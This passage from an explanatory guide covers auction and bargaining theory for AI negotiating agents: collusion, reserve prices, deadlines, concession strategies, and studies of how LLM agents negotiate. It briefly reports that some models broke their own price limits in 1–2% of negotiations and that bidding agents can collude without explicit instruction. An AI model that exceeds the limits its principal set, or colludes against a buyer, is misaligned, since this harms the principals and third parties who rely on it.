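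This makes regulation difficult, because a harmless-looking phrase can raise prices without mentioning rivals. It also means a seller can cause collusion by accident, though the seller may still be held responsible. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." A contractor should test its instructions in repeated simulated auctions and record the results.

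Publishing past bids reduced collusion among Q-learning bidders, but contractors with an explicit agreement could use the same information to catch anyone who broke it. A buyer that doesn't know which kind of collusion it faces can give the full record to an auditor and tell each contractor only whether it won.

The buyer can protect itself more directly with a reserve price. If it announces a reserve price of 60 in the running case, it pays 60 to contractor 1 under the second-price rule whether or not contractor 2 takes part, so the contractors gain nothing from their agreement. The drawback is still the small risk of getting no bids.

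The buyer should calculate the reserve price instead of asking a language model to choose one. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) had agents act as sellers in 60 second-price auctions each and set the lowest price they would accept. The average was 16 for GPT-4o, 18 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 27 for people. These averages are all below the most profitable reserve prices, which are about 42 and 63 for the two distributions of bidders' values in the experiment.

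The agents still earned slightly more on average than people did, because competition between bidders usually pushed the price above the reserve. Colluding bidders remove that competition, and the seller can then end up selling at the reserve price.

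## The rules of bargaining against a deadline

An auction works only if contractors compete. If just one contractor can do the job, the buyer has to bargain with it. Suppose only contractor 1 is available. The job is worth 120 to the buyer and costs the contractor 40, so they have a surplus of 80 to divide.

### Offer, accept, counter or leave

The standard procedure for two parties is the alternating offers protocol. One party makes an offer. The other can accept it, leave without a deal, or make a counter-offer, which the first party can answer in the same three ways. The rules set a deadline, measured in turns or clock time. If neither party has accepted an offer by then, there is no deal and both gain nothing.

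A turn limit determines in advance who makes the last offer, and it is easier for a language model to follow than a clock it can't see. Under a clock limit, each party can try to send an offer so late that the other has time to accept it but not to counter it. An agent that answers in two seconds can wait longer than one that needs ten. Because late offers leave little time for a reply, the rules should state whether an acceptance counts if it is sent before the deadline but arrives after it.

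The Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol is the most widely adopted version for more than two parties, according to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025). *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) sets out its rules. The parties take turns in a fixed order. Each can accept the latest offer, replace it with a new one, or walk away, which ends the talks for everyone. An offer becomes a deal once all the other parties have accepted it in succession. If agent 1 makes an offer, agent 2 replaces it, and agents 3 and 1 accept the replacement, all three have agreed on agent 2's terms.

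This protocol suits a deal that needs everyone's consent, such as a data-cleaning contract that the company hosting the data must also approve. A buyer choosing between three contractors should bargain with each one separately, because under this protocol the two that lose the job would have to agree to the result.

Aydoğan and colleagues also designed a protocol in which every party makes an offer and then everyone votes on each offer. The agents learn more about what the others would accept, but a full round with three parties takes 12 messages, compared with 3 under the stacked protocol. The stacked protocol produced more total value in a test of 600 simulated negotiations per protocol, each with a three-minute deadline. All the agents in this test conceded quickly, so the result may not hold for tougher bargainers.

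### What the last move is worth

Delay usually makes a deal worth less, and *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* gives perishable goods and inflation as reasons. In the running case, suppose each round of delay multiplies the surplus by 0.9, so it falls from 80 to 72 and then to 64.8. Both parties know these figures, and each cares only about its own gain. The Swedish economist Ingolf Ståhl showed in 1972 how to solve such a game by starting from the last round and working backwards.

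Suppose the rules allow three rounds, and the buyer makes the offers in rounds 1 and 3.

- In round 3, a surplus of 64.8 is left. The contractor gets nothing if it refuses, so the buyer can keep practically all of it.
- In round 2, a surplus of 72 is left. The contractor must offer the buyer 64.8, because the buyer could get that much by waiting. The contractor keeps 7.2.
- In round 1, the whole 80 is available. The buyer must offer the contractor 7.2 and keeps 72.8.

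The buyer therefore opens with a price of 47.2, and the contractor accepts at once. With only two rounds, the contractor makes the last offer and could keep all 72 of the remaining surplus, so the buyer has to offer it 72 in round 1. That makes the price 112, which is 64.8 more than the buyer pays with three rounds.

| Rounds allowed | Who makes the last offer | Price | Buyer's gain | Contractor's gain |
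|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buyer | 40.0 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Contractor | 112.0 | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| 3 | Buyer | 47.2 | 72.8 | 7.2 |
| 4 | Contractor | 105.5 | 14.5 | 65.5 |
| 5 | Buyer | 53.0 | 67.0 | 13.0 |
| 10 | Contractor | 92.6 | 27.4 | 52.6 |
| 11 | Buyer | 64.7 | 55.3 | 24.7 |
| No limit | Nobody | 77.9 | 42.1 | 37.9 |

Without a limit, there is no last round to start from. Ariel Rubinstein solved this version in 1982, in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Let *x* be the share of the surplus that goes to whoever is making the offer. The other party could reject the offer and make its own in the next round, when it would get *x* of a surplus 0.9 times as large. It will therefore accept 0.9*x* now. The two shares add up to 1, so

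*x* + 0.9*x* = 1, which gives *x* = 1/1.9, or 52.6%.

The buyer keeps 42.1 and pays 77.9. If the contractor made the first offer, the price would be 82.1. Patience affects the price more than going first does. If each round of delay multiplied the contractor's gain by 0.8 but the buyer's by 0.9, the buyer's share would be (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 71%, and the price would drop to 62.9.

Software agents can exchange offers in seconds, so a round of delay may barely shrink the surplus. Without a deadline, the price then approaches 80, which splits the surplus equally and is also the Nash bargaining solution to this case. With a deadline, the last move becomes more valuable as the loss per round gets smaller. If each round multiplies the surplus by 0.999, the buyer pays 40.1 with three rounds and 119.9 with two.

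The number of rounds and the right to the last offer are therefore worth negotiating before the price. If neither party will give up the last offer, they can have a neutral platform end the talks at random, with a 10% chance after each rejected offer. Neither party can then time a final offer, because neither knows which offer will be the last. If delay itself doesn't shrink the surplus, this risk has the same effect as multiplying the surplus by 0.9 after each rejected offer, so the price is again 77.9.

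The last offer loses its power if the parties can extend the deadline, because a contractor that expects the talks to resume tomorrow has no reason to accept 40.1 today.

Private costs also weaken the buyer's position when it makes the final offer. In the running case, the buyer knows only that the contractor's cost lies between 0 and 100. Its best final offer is 60, which 60% of contractors would accept, for an average gain of 36. Contractor 1 makes a profit of 20 because the buyer can't see its cost. But a contractor with a cost of 70 would refuse, and a surplus of 50 would be lost.

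### Deadlines the other side can't see

Each party may also have its own deadline and keep it secret. Suppose contractor 1 needs an answer by Wednesday, when another customer wants its machines, while the buyer can wait until Friday. In 1999, Sandholm and the economist Nir Vulkan analysed this situation in a model where either party can make or accept an offer at any time. They proved that in equilibrium both parties wait until the earlier deadline, when the party that has reached it concedes everything. Contractor 1 would therefore agree to a price of 40 on Wednesday. If the buyer's deadline were Tuesday, the buyer would agree to pay 120 that day.

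To see why neither party proposes a compromise, suppose the contractor offers a price of 80 on Monday. A contractor that expected to outlast the buyer would hold out for more, so the offer suggests that its deadline is close, and the buyer should refuse and wait. If the buyer accepts, the contractor learns that the buyer was also short of time and that waiting would have been better than making the offer.

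The result depends on strong assumptions. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, note that both parties must know the size of the surplus and how likely each possible deadline is. The deadlines must also be completely firm. Under these conditions, the cost of delay has no effect on how the parties divide the surplus. The model also assumes that the final concession arrives, but an agent that waits until the last second could lose the whole 80 to a dropped connection.

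Fatima and colleagues relaxed the assumption about information by having each agent know two possible reservation values and two possible deadlines for the other, with a probability for each. The party with the later deadline still gets the whole surplus, but it has to decide which of the other's possible deadlines to plan for.

Suppose the buyer benefits from a later agreement and believes the contractor's deadline is either Wednesday or Friday. The buyer can raise its offer to the contractor's cost by Wednesday, or wait until Friday and risk losing the deal. In one set of simulations, planning for the later deadline was better on average only when the chance of the earlier one was below about 30%. That threshold rose as the gap between the two deadlines widened.

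In these models, a party that reveals an early deadline tells the other how long to wait. A principal should therefore keep its deadline as private as its reservation value. An agent that writes "we need to settle this by Wednesday" could cost the contractor its whole profit.

A sudden concession can reveal a deadline too. In *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025), only the party making the offers knows when the final period has come. In one equilibrium, it keeps trying for its own preferred terms until then, so offering the other side's preferred terms reveals that time has run out. The other side benefits from not knowing the time, because it can reasonably reject a poor offer in the hope of a better one later.

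An announced deadline can still help a party that also makes the last offer. If the rules end the talks for both parties at noon on Friday and let the buyer make the last offer, the contractor gains nothing by waiting.

### How fast to concede

An agent that doesn't know the other side's preferences or deadline can't calculate an equilibrium. Many negotiation programs use a simpler rule, which moves the offer towards the reservation value as time passes. The best-known version comes from *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998), which grew out of a project on agents that arranged services for British Telecom, such as credit checks and network designs. For a buyer, the rule is

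offer = opening offer + (ceiling − opening offer) × *s*^*p*,

where *s* is the share of the time that has passed. The exponent *p* determines when the buyer concedes. A high exponent delays most of the concession until the end, while a low one brings it forward. Faratin and colleagues write the exponent as 1/β, and call late conceders "Boulware" and early ones "Conceder". Code from TU Delft, a Dutch university, adds a "Hardliner" that never concedes.

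An agent accepts an offer if it is better than the counter-offer the agent was about to send. The table shows a buyer that opens at 50 and will pay at most 120. The last column assumes that contractor 1 opens at 110, lowers its price at a steady rate towards its cost of 40, and has the same deadline as the buyer.

| Exponent | Offer after 10% of the time | Offer halfway | Offer after 90% of the time | Deal with contractor 1 |
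|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (late) | 50 | 52 | 91 | 61, after 70% of the time |
| 1 (steady) | 57 | 85 | 113 | 80, after 43% of the time |
| 0.2 (early) | 94 | 111 | 119 | 99, after 16% of the time |

Conceding late benefits the buyer here because the contractor keeps lowering its price and delay costs nothing. If delay cost the buyer 10 for every tenth of the time, a buyer that conceded late would lose about 11 overall, one that conceded steadily would lose about 3, and one that conceded early would gain about 5.

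Late concession can also lose a deal. Suppose the buyer faces contractor 2, whose cost is 70 and whose deadline is halfway through the buyer's time. A buyer who concedes late is offering only 52 by then, so contractor 2 leaves and the two sides lose a surplus of 50. If contractor 2 also opens at 110 and concedes steadily, a buyer who concedes steadily would agree with it at 78, before the contractor's deadline.

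Faratin and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested such rules against one another in simulations with long deadlines. Late conceders made large gains when they reached a deal, but reached significantly fewer deals than any other group. Steady conceders earned the most on average, and early conceders did poorly because they gave too much away. When each message carried a charge, late conceders did worse than early ones because they exchanged the most messages. The late conceders tested were extremely stubborn, and less stubborn versions did better.

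Every version of the rule reaches the ceiling by the deadline, so if contractor 1 keeps asking for 110, even the late-conceding buyer accepts once 97% of the time has passed. The principal can limit this loss by setting the rule's final price below the true ceiling, at the risk of missing some worthwhile deals.

An agent can also base its concessions on what the other side does. Faratin and colleagues tested several such rules, including one that matches the other side's last concession as a percentage. This rule favours the buyer, whose price is lower. If the buyer offers 50 and the contractor asks for 110, a 10% concession raises the buyer's offer by 5 but lowers the contractor's price by 11. A contractor's agent should therefore match the amount of the concession instead.

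Competition should also slow concessions, since a buyer bargaining with three contractors at once has less reason to give way to any one of them. One rule gives an agent more time before it must concede fully if it is negotiating with more parties, and less time as those talks drag on.

MiCRO, a strategy from 2022, does not take the time left into account. It ranks all possible offers from best to worst for itself and moves down the list only when the other side has made at least as many different offers as it has. If a contractor keeps repeating 110, a buyer using MiCRO will not improve on its latest offer. MiCRO finished ninth out of 19 in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest for negotiation programs, and second out of 15 in 2023.

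But the outcome depends heavily on the range of prices the rules allow. If that range is 0 to 160, a buyer and a contractor that both use MiCRO start at opposite ends and meet at 80. If it is 0 to 200, they meet at 100. With the wider range, each takes about 100 steps to get there if prices are in whole numbers, but about 10,000 if prices are in hundredths, and the deadline may come first. Its creators intended MiCRO as a benchmark for other strategies and did not recommend it for practical use.

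Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended concession matching to negotiations with several parties, where an agent must choose whose concessions to match. If two agents matched whoever had conceded most, they would keep responding to each other while a third conceded nothing. The researchers' agent therefore matches the party that has conceded least. It outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 contests.

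### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

Better bargaining can't rescue every deal. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no protocol can do so when three conditions hold:

- The buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent of each other, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a deal is worthwhile.
- Both parties take part voluntarily, so neither can expect to lose by it.
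- The protocol balances its budget, which means that the seller receives what the buyer pays and nobody else adds money.

In the running case, a protocol could remove any gain from lying, as a second-price auction does for bidders, by charging the buyer the contractor's stated cost of 40 and paying the contractor the buyer's stated value of 120. But somebody would have to supply the missing 80. Without that money, the parties' own statements have to affect the price, which gives the buyer a reason to understate its value and the contractor a reason to overstate its cost. As a result, they miss some deals that would have produced a small surplus.

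Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In the best-known equilibrium of this game, they trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25, and on average they obtain 84% of the available surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no protocol satisfying their conditions can achieve a higher average surplus in this example.

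The theorem doesn't apply if both parties know that a deal is always worthwhile. In the running case, a fixed price of 100 would secure every deal, because no contractor costs more than that. The buyer might still refuse that price, because it would gain only 20, compared with an average of 36 from a final offer of 60.

The loss can also come from delay. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2023) describe a 1992 model by Peter Cramton in which the parties eventually trade whenever there is a surplus, but lose part of it by waiting. A principal should therefore expect some failed or slow negotiations even from an excellent agent. The deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, is a poor measure on its own because an agent can easily raise it by accepting worse prices.

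### How people bargain as time runs out

People reach many of their agreements just before the deadline. Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker documented this deadline effect in laboratory bargaining in 1988. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, report that changing the details of an experiment alters the effect far less than it alters the terms of the agreements. They also cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial.

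Gneezy and colleagues tested whether people use the last move as theory predicts. A proposer offered a responder part of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. After a rejection, the proposer could make a higher offer or end the game, leaving both with nothing. Without a deadline, a selfish proposer would always prefer making a higher offer to getting nothing, so the responder should hold out for 24 tokens. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer 1 token.

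| Condition | Responder's predicted tokens | Average tokens in agreements | Games without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 24 | 13.3 | 13% |
| Three minutes | 1 | 11.5 | 20% |
| One minute | 1 | 10.5 | 22% |

The deadline shifted the division in the predicted direction, but by 2 or 3 tokens instead of 23. On a surplus of 80, that would be a shift of 6 to 9. People often refused divisions they considered unfair, even when refusing cost them money. An agent that follows the three-round calculation and opens at 47.2 may therefore get no deal from a human contractor.

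Competition strengthened the deadline's effect. When the proposer could turn to a second responder after failing with the first, the average accepted offer was 10.6 tokens without a deadline and 8.5 with a three-minute one. In the last five games with the deadline, the average fell to 7.1. A deadline should therefore help a buyer more when it has another contractor to turn to.

Shorter deadlines also cause more failures. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* reports that time pressure had little effect on opening proposals, concessions and final terms, but made disagreements more frequent. The increase was larger among pairs whose opening proposals conflicted more sharply. If the buyer opens at 50 and a human contractor at 110, a very short deadline risks the whole surplus of 80 for a modest improvement in price.

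## How language-model agents bargain

People leave many agreements until just before a deadline, which works only if they know how much time remains. A language model without a clock can only guess how long it takes to write its text. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested how language models negotiate under real-time deadlines.

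### A job offer with a time limit

Two agents running the same model played a hiring manager and a job candidate. They had to agree on seven terms: salary, start date, location, vacation, training budget, first salary review and the start of insurance. Each agent had a private table that gave points for every possible choice on each term, and an outside option worth 4,500 points.

On salary, one side's gain is the other's loss, but other terms allow trades. The earliest start date is worth 4,000 points to the manager, while the latest is worth only 1,200 to the candidate. Ten days of vacation are worth 4,000 to the candidate, while giving none is worth only 1,200 to the manager. Settling at the midpoint on both terms gives each side 2,600 points. If the manager gets the early start and the candidate gets the vacation, each gets 4,000. The agents have to talk to find such trades, which takes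 time.

Each negotiation had a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. For each message, the simulator deducted the time a person would need to speak it at 150 words a minute, and both agents were told this. The first model tested was GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Its average message of 93 words used 37 seconds. In one condition, the agents received the total time once, at the start. In the other, they also received the time left at every turn, in a note such as "137 seconds left".

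| Time limit | Deals when agents knew only the total time | Deals with a countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| 300 seconds | 1 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| 360 seconds | 11 of 100 | 56 of 100 |
| All | 12 of 300 | 97 of 300 |

The countdown hardly changed what the agents offered. In both conditions, their last offers had a combined value of about 19,500 points for the two sides, more than twice the 9,000 points their outside options were worth. Agents without a countdown kept making counter-offers until time ran out. The odds that an agent accepted an offer were 6.4 times as high when there was a countdown, after adjusting for the deadline and how generous the offer was.

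The same model closed 98% to 100% of deals when the limit was 5 to 9 messages in total rather than a length of time. In the five negotiations that failed, an agent had deliberately taken its outside option. The timed negotiations without a countdown had averaged 6.7 messages, so those agents had enough turns to agree. In the running case, where the surplus is 80, a 4% deal rate would be worth about 3 on average, and a 99% rate about 79.

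Sehgal and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the model cannot tell time. A turn limit also changes the task in other ways, since long messages no longer use up negotiating time. The model might also lose track of a deadline it read many messages earlier, or know that time is short and fail to act on it. The researchers also did not test people, who might have missed some deals too if they had heard the limit only once.

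### Other models and other reminders

The results varied widely across the ten model configurations tested. The last two columns come from the runs without a countdown.

| Model | Deal rate, total time only (%) | Deal rate with countdown (%) | Messages per negotiation | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7 | 72.0 | 5.8 | 106 |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 31.3 | 31.7 | 7.7 | 48 |
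| GPT-5-mini | 12.3 | 26.7 | 3.8 | 99 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0 | 32.3 | 6.7 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 141 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 153 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 142 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 49 |

The countdown made a statistically significant difference in five of the ten configurations. GPT-4.1 did best, although it doesn't reason separately before it answers. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-8B took so long to reason before each message that it ran out of time after about two messages.

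A low deal rate in this test may partly reflect long messages. A message of 208 words takes 83 seconds to speak, so the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents had time for only about three messages, which leaves little room to make an offer, counter it and accept. GPT-5.1 has the same problem. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did badly mainly because it lacked bargaining skill, but message length may be a simpler explanation.

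The researchers also tested whether agents needed an exact countdown. They replaced it with a note at every turn that said only that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed more deals with this note than with the countdown, so it didn't need an exact figure to start accepting offers.

In one of two further tests in May 2026, agents saw the original time limit again at every turn. In the other, they had to estimate the elapsed and remaining time before acting. Results drifted between batches, so each test had its own baseline. Each deal rate in the table is a percentage of 300 negotiations.

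| Model | Test 1: total time once | Total time at every turn | Countdown | Test 2: total time once | Own estimate | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.0 | 47.3 | 68.0 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2.3 | 6.7 | 23.0 | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0 | 16.3 | 28.0 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little, but much less than the countdown did. Estimating the time worked better than the countdown for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, less well for GPT-4.1, and not at all for GPT-5-mini. When the researchers removed the deduction for speaking time, GPT-5-mini closed 95% to 98% of deals if it was given only the limit, but 21% to 60% if it had to estimate the time. The researchers can't explain why the same instruction helps one model and harms another.

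### Count turns or supply a clock

The practical rule is to set the limit in turns where possible, once the parties have settled who will make the last offer.

If the deadline has to be in clock time, the principal's own software should add the time left to every message its agent reads. That figure should allow for the time the agent needs to reply, because an agent that takes 50 seconds to answer is already too late with 40 seconds left. The principal should also cap message length and run practice negotiations with different reasoning settings.

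A generous deadline removes most of the problem. When speaking time didn't count against a 30-second deadline, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 1% of deals if it knew only the total time and 84% if it had a countdown. With two minutes or more, it closed nearly all deals in both conditions. Agents that exchange plain text at full speed over an hour may never have this problem, but agents that speak on the telephone or wait for human approval might.

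In a second, harder hiring scenario, GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals without a countdown and at most 5% with one. A countdown therefore does little to help an agent that needs more time than it has. Sehgal and colleagues gave both agents the countdown, so their results don't show how an agent with one would fare against an agent without.

Urgent wording is riskier than a countdown because it may also change the price an agent accepts. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two agents running Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, bargained over the price of one item. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, shifted the prices the agents agreed on. That instruction explicitly allowed a concession, so urgent wording alone may cost the principal less. A principal should still check the prices as well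 as the number of deals.

### What a high deal rate hides

An agent can close every deal and still bargain badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test that separates how well an agent bargains from how often it reaches a deal. Each agent bargains over a single price with a scripted opponent that has a hidden reservation value, a level of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. A language model puts the opponent's decisions into words but does not influence its prices. Because the researchers know the opponent's reservation value and rules, they can calculate how much of the surplus the agent got and how much the best possible strategy would have earned.

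Each of the 13 models took part in 1,800 negotiations. In a third of these, the two reservation values left no room for a deal. The table covers the other two-thirds. With every offer, the scripts in the last three rows move a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to their reservation value.

| Agent | Deal rate (%) | Share of surplus when it made a deal (%) | Share of surplus overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
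| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 69.9 | 69.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 72.1 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.8 | 64.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.5 | 63.3 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 98.2 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1 | 60.6 | 60.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 97.1 | 61.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 53.5 | 53.1 |
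| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 99.9 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2 | 36.3 | 18.9 |
| Script that concedes 30% | 99.9 | 38.7 | 38.7 |
| Script that concedes 10% | 94.5 | 30.7 | 29.0 |
| Script that concedes 1% | 92.2 | 29.6 | 27.3 |

Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the highest deal rate of any model but kept only about half of the surplus. In the running case, that would be 42 out of 80, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also did worse than all three scripts. The best models earned only about 77% as much as the calculated best strategy.

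These deal rates are far higher than those in the timed job negotiations. TERMS-Bench limits the number of rounds and has agents negotiate only the price, so the difference is consistent with the finding that models cope well with turn limits.

The models were good at recognising when no deal was possible. In those negotiations, twelve models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6 Plus agreed to one 0.17% of the time. But Qwen3.6 Plus, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1 committed serious violations, such as breaking their own price limit, in 1% to 2% of all negotiations, which is a reason to check limits outside the model.

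### Friendly words and early concessions

Some of the scripted opponents used words that reflected their true stance, while otherwise similar ones revealed little. All 13 models did worse against the more revealing opponents, even though the extra information should help a skilled negotiator. The difference ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points of the surplus, and for nine models it was too large to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm language leads the models to concede too much and that pressure makes them behave erratically. In the running case, 6.3 points would be a loss of about 5.

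Seeing a market price partly protects agents from an opponent's words. The researchers repeated the test on 11 of the models with price data for 831 products sold on Amazon, where the agents could see a public market price. The opponent's words did less harm to every model, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. A company buying data cleaning could give its agent the prices of recent comparable jobs, so the agent can judge an offer by more than the contractor's tone.

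The models also learned little about their opponents. Each agent had to state its estimate of the opponent's limit, urgency and stance in every round, but the leading models' estimates either stayed equally inaccurate or got worse over ten rounds.

Each model had a recognisable bargaining style that changed little between opponents. Some opened with a tough demand and held to it, some opened with a tough demand and then gave way, and others accepted quickly. A contractor that knows which model the buyer uses could therefore predict how the buyer's agent will concede, and hold out if that model usually gives way.

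The scripted opponent that makes these measurements possible also restricts what they can show. It follows the same formula throughout and moves its price only towards its own limit, so an agent that does well against it might do worse against a contractor's agent that bluffs or invents a competing customer.

Conceding too early and failing to accept in time are opposite mistakes, so an instruction that corrects one can make the other worse. Reminding an agent to hurry doesn't help if it already takes the first proposal it receives, as many agents did when hiring contractors in a simulated market. A principal therefore has to find out which mistake its own model makes before adjusting the instructions.

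### Strong and weak agents in one market

A principal usually can't choose the model on the other side. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents of different strength traded real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The agents then posted ads, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone.

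The company ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants exchanged goods based on one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with an Opus agent made about two more deals on average than people with a Haiku agent. Across all four runs, an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about an eighth of the average price, which was $20.05. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

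If the two sides in the running case would otherwise agree on a price of 80, a shift of an eighth would move it by 10. This estimate is rough because nobody knows the surplus on a second-hand bike, and the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides, participants' fairness ratings averaged 4.06 for Haiku's deals and 4.05 for Opus's. When the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other ranked the results of all the runs, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. With so few people, the test could easily have missed a modest preference for Opus, but such a close result would be surprising if the disadvantage had been obvious.

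A seller who receives $38 for a broken bike cannot know that another agent would have got $65. The seller's satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent bargains. A company can learn more by having its agent replay past negotiations against a stronger model and comparing the prices.

Small losses also add up. In one version of Zhang and colleagues' test, an agent made a series of purchases for resale and had to cover its running costs from the profits. The five strongest models survived every session, while GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in half of its sessions. Each model played only a few sessions, so the exact rates mean little, but a firm that overpays slightly on every contract could plausibly end up with no profit.

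### Hard bargaining and friendly bargaining

Some participants in Project Deal told their agents to bargain hard, including one who asked for lowball opening offers. Another participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for that, the difference was about $1 and could easily be due to chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less, and aggressive sellers weren't significantly more likely to sell.

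Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in other ways. The participants were also colleagues trading in a good-natured market. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra that found people's prompts do affect how their agents perform.

A much larger experiment supports that view. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), 278 people from more than 40 countries competed by writing instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. The exercises included the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own). An agent could score high on both or low on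 both.

Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warm agents got better results than cold ones because they reached more deals. When negotiations over several terms did end in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations ran longer, and long conversations more often ended without agreement. Running long would hurt them even more under a deadline.

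In the running case, suppose a friendly buyer's agent closes 95% of its deals with contractor 1 at a price of 70, for an average gain of 47.5. A tougher agent that pays 60 gains more on average only if it closes more than 79% of its deals. If the buyer could turn to contractor 2 and gain 25 when talks failed, that threshold would fall to 68%. Firm instructions therefore suit a principal better when it has a good alternative.

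In the competition, warm agents asked more questions, thanked the other side more and used more positive language, and all three habits were correlated with a higher deal rate. The habits may not have caused the higher rate, since people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Questions are useful when several terms are open, because an agent that learns that a job candidate cares most about vacation can offer it in exchange for an early start.

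The two results are compatible because Vaccaro and colleagues could detect much smaller effects in 180,000 negotiations than Anthropic could with 69 people. Instructions could affect the outcome, but less than the model does. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026), a more controlled sequel, supports this. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and Claude agents traded the books for them. The researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model made the bigger difference to an agent's results. Both of Anthropic's experiments used its own staff and models, so the same comparison by another group would be useful.

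The agents in the book market traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Neither a better model nor tougher instructions can solve this problem. Each agent had only a chat of about five minutes to learn its owner's taste. When the researchers asked both to rank ten books, the agent and its owner agreed on the order of 61% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agent was still wrong about almost two pairs in five. An agent in Project Deal also lacked information about its owner, and bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

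A buyer that cares only about price needs to give its agent only one number. If delivery dates and error rates are also negotiable, the agent needs to know how much a day's delay or an extra percentage point of errors would cost the buyer. Without those figures, it may bargain skilfully but agree to a contract that doesn't suit the buyer.

### Giving away the worst acceptable price

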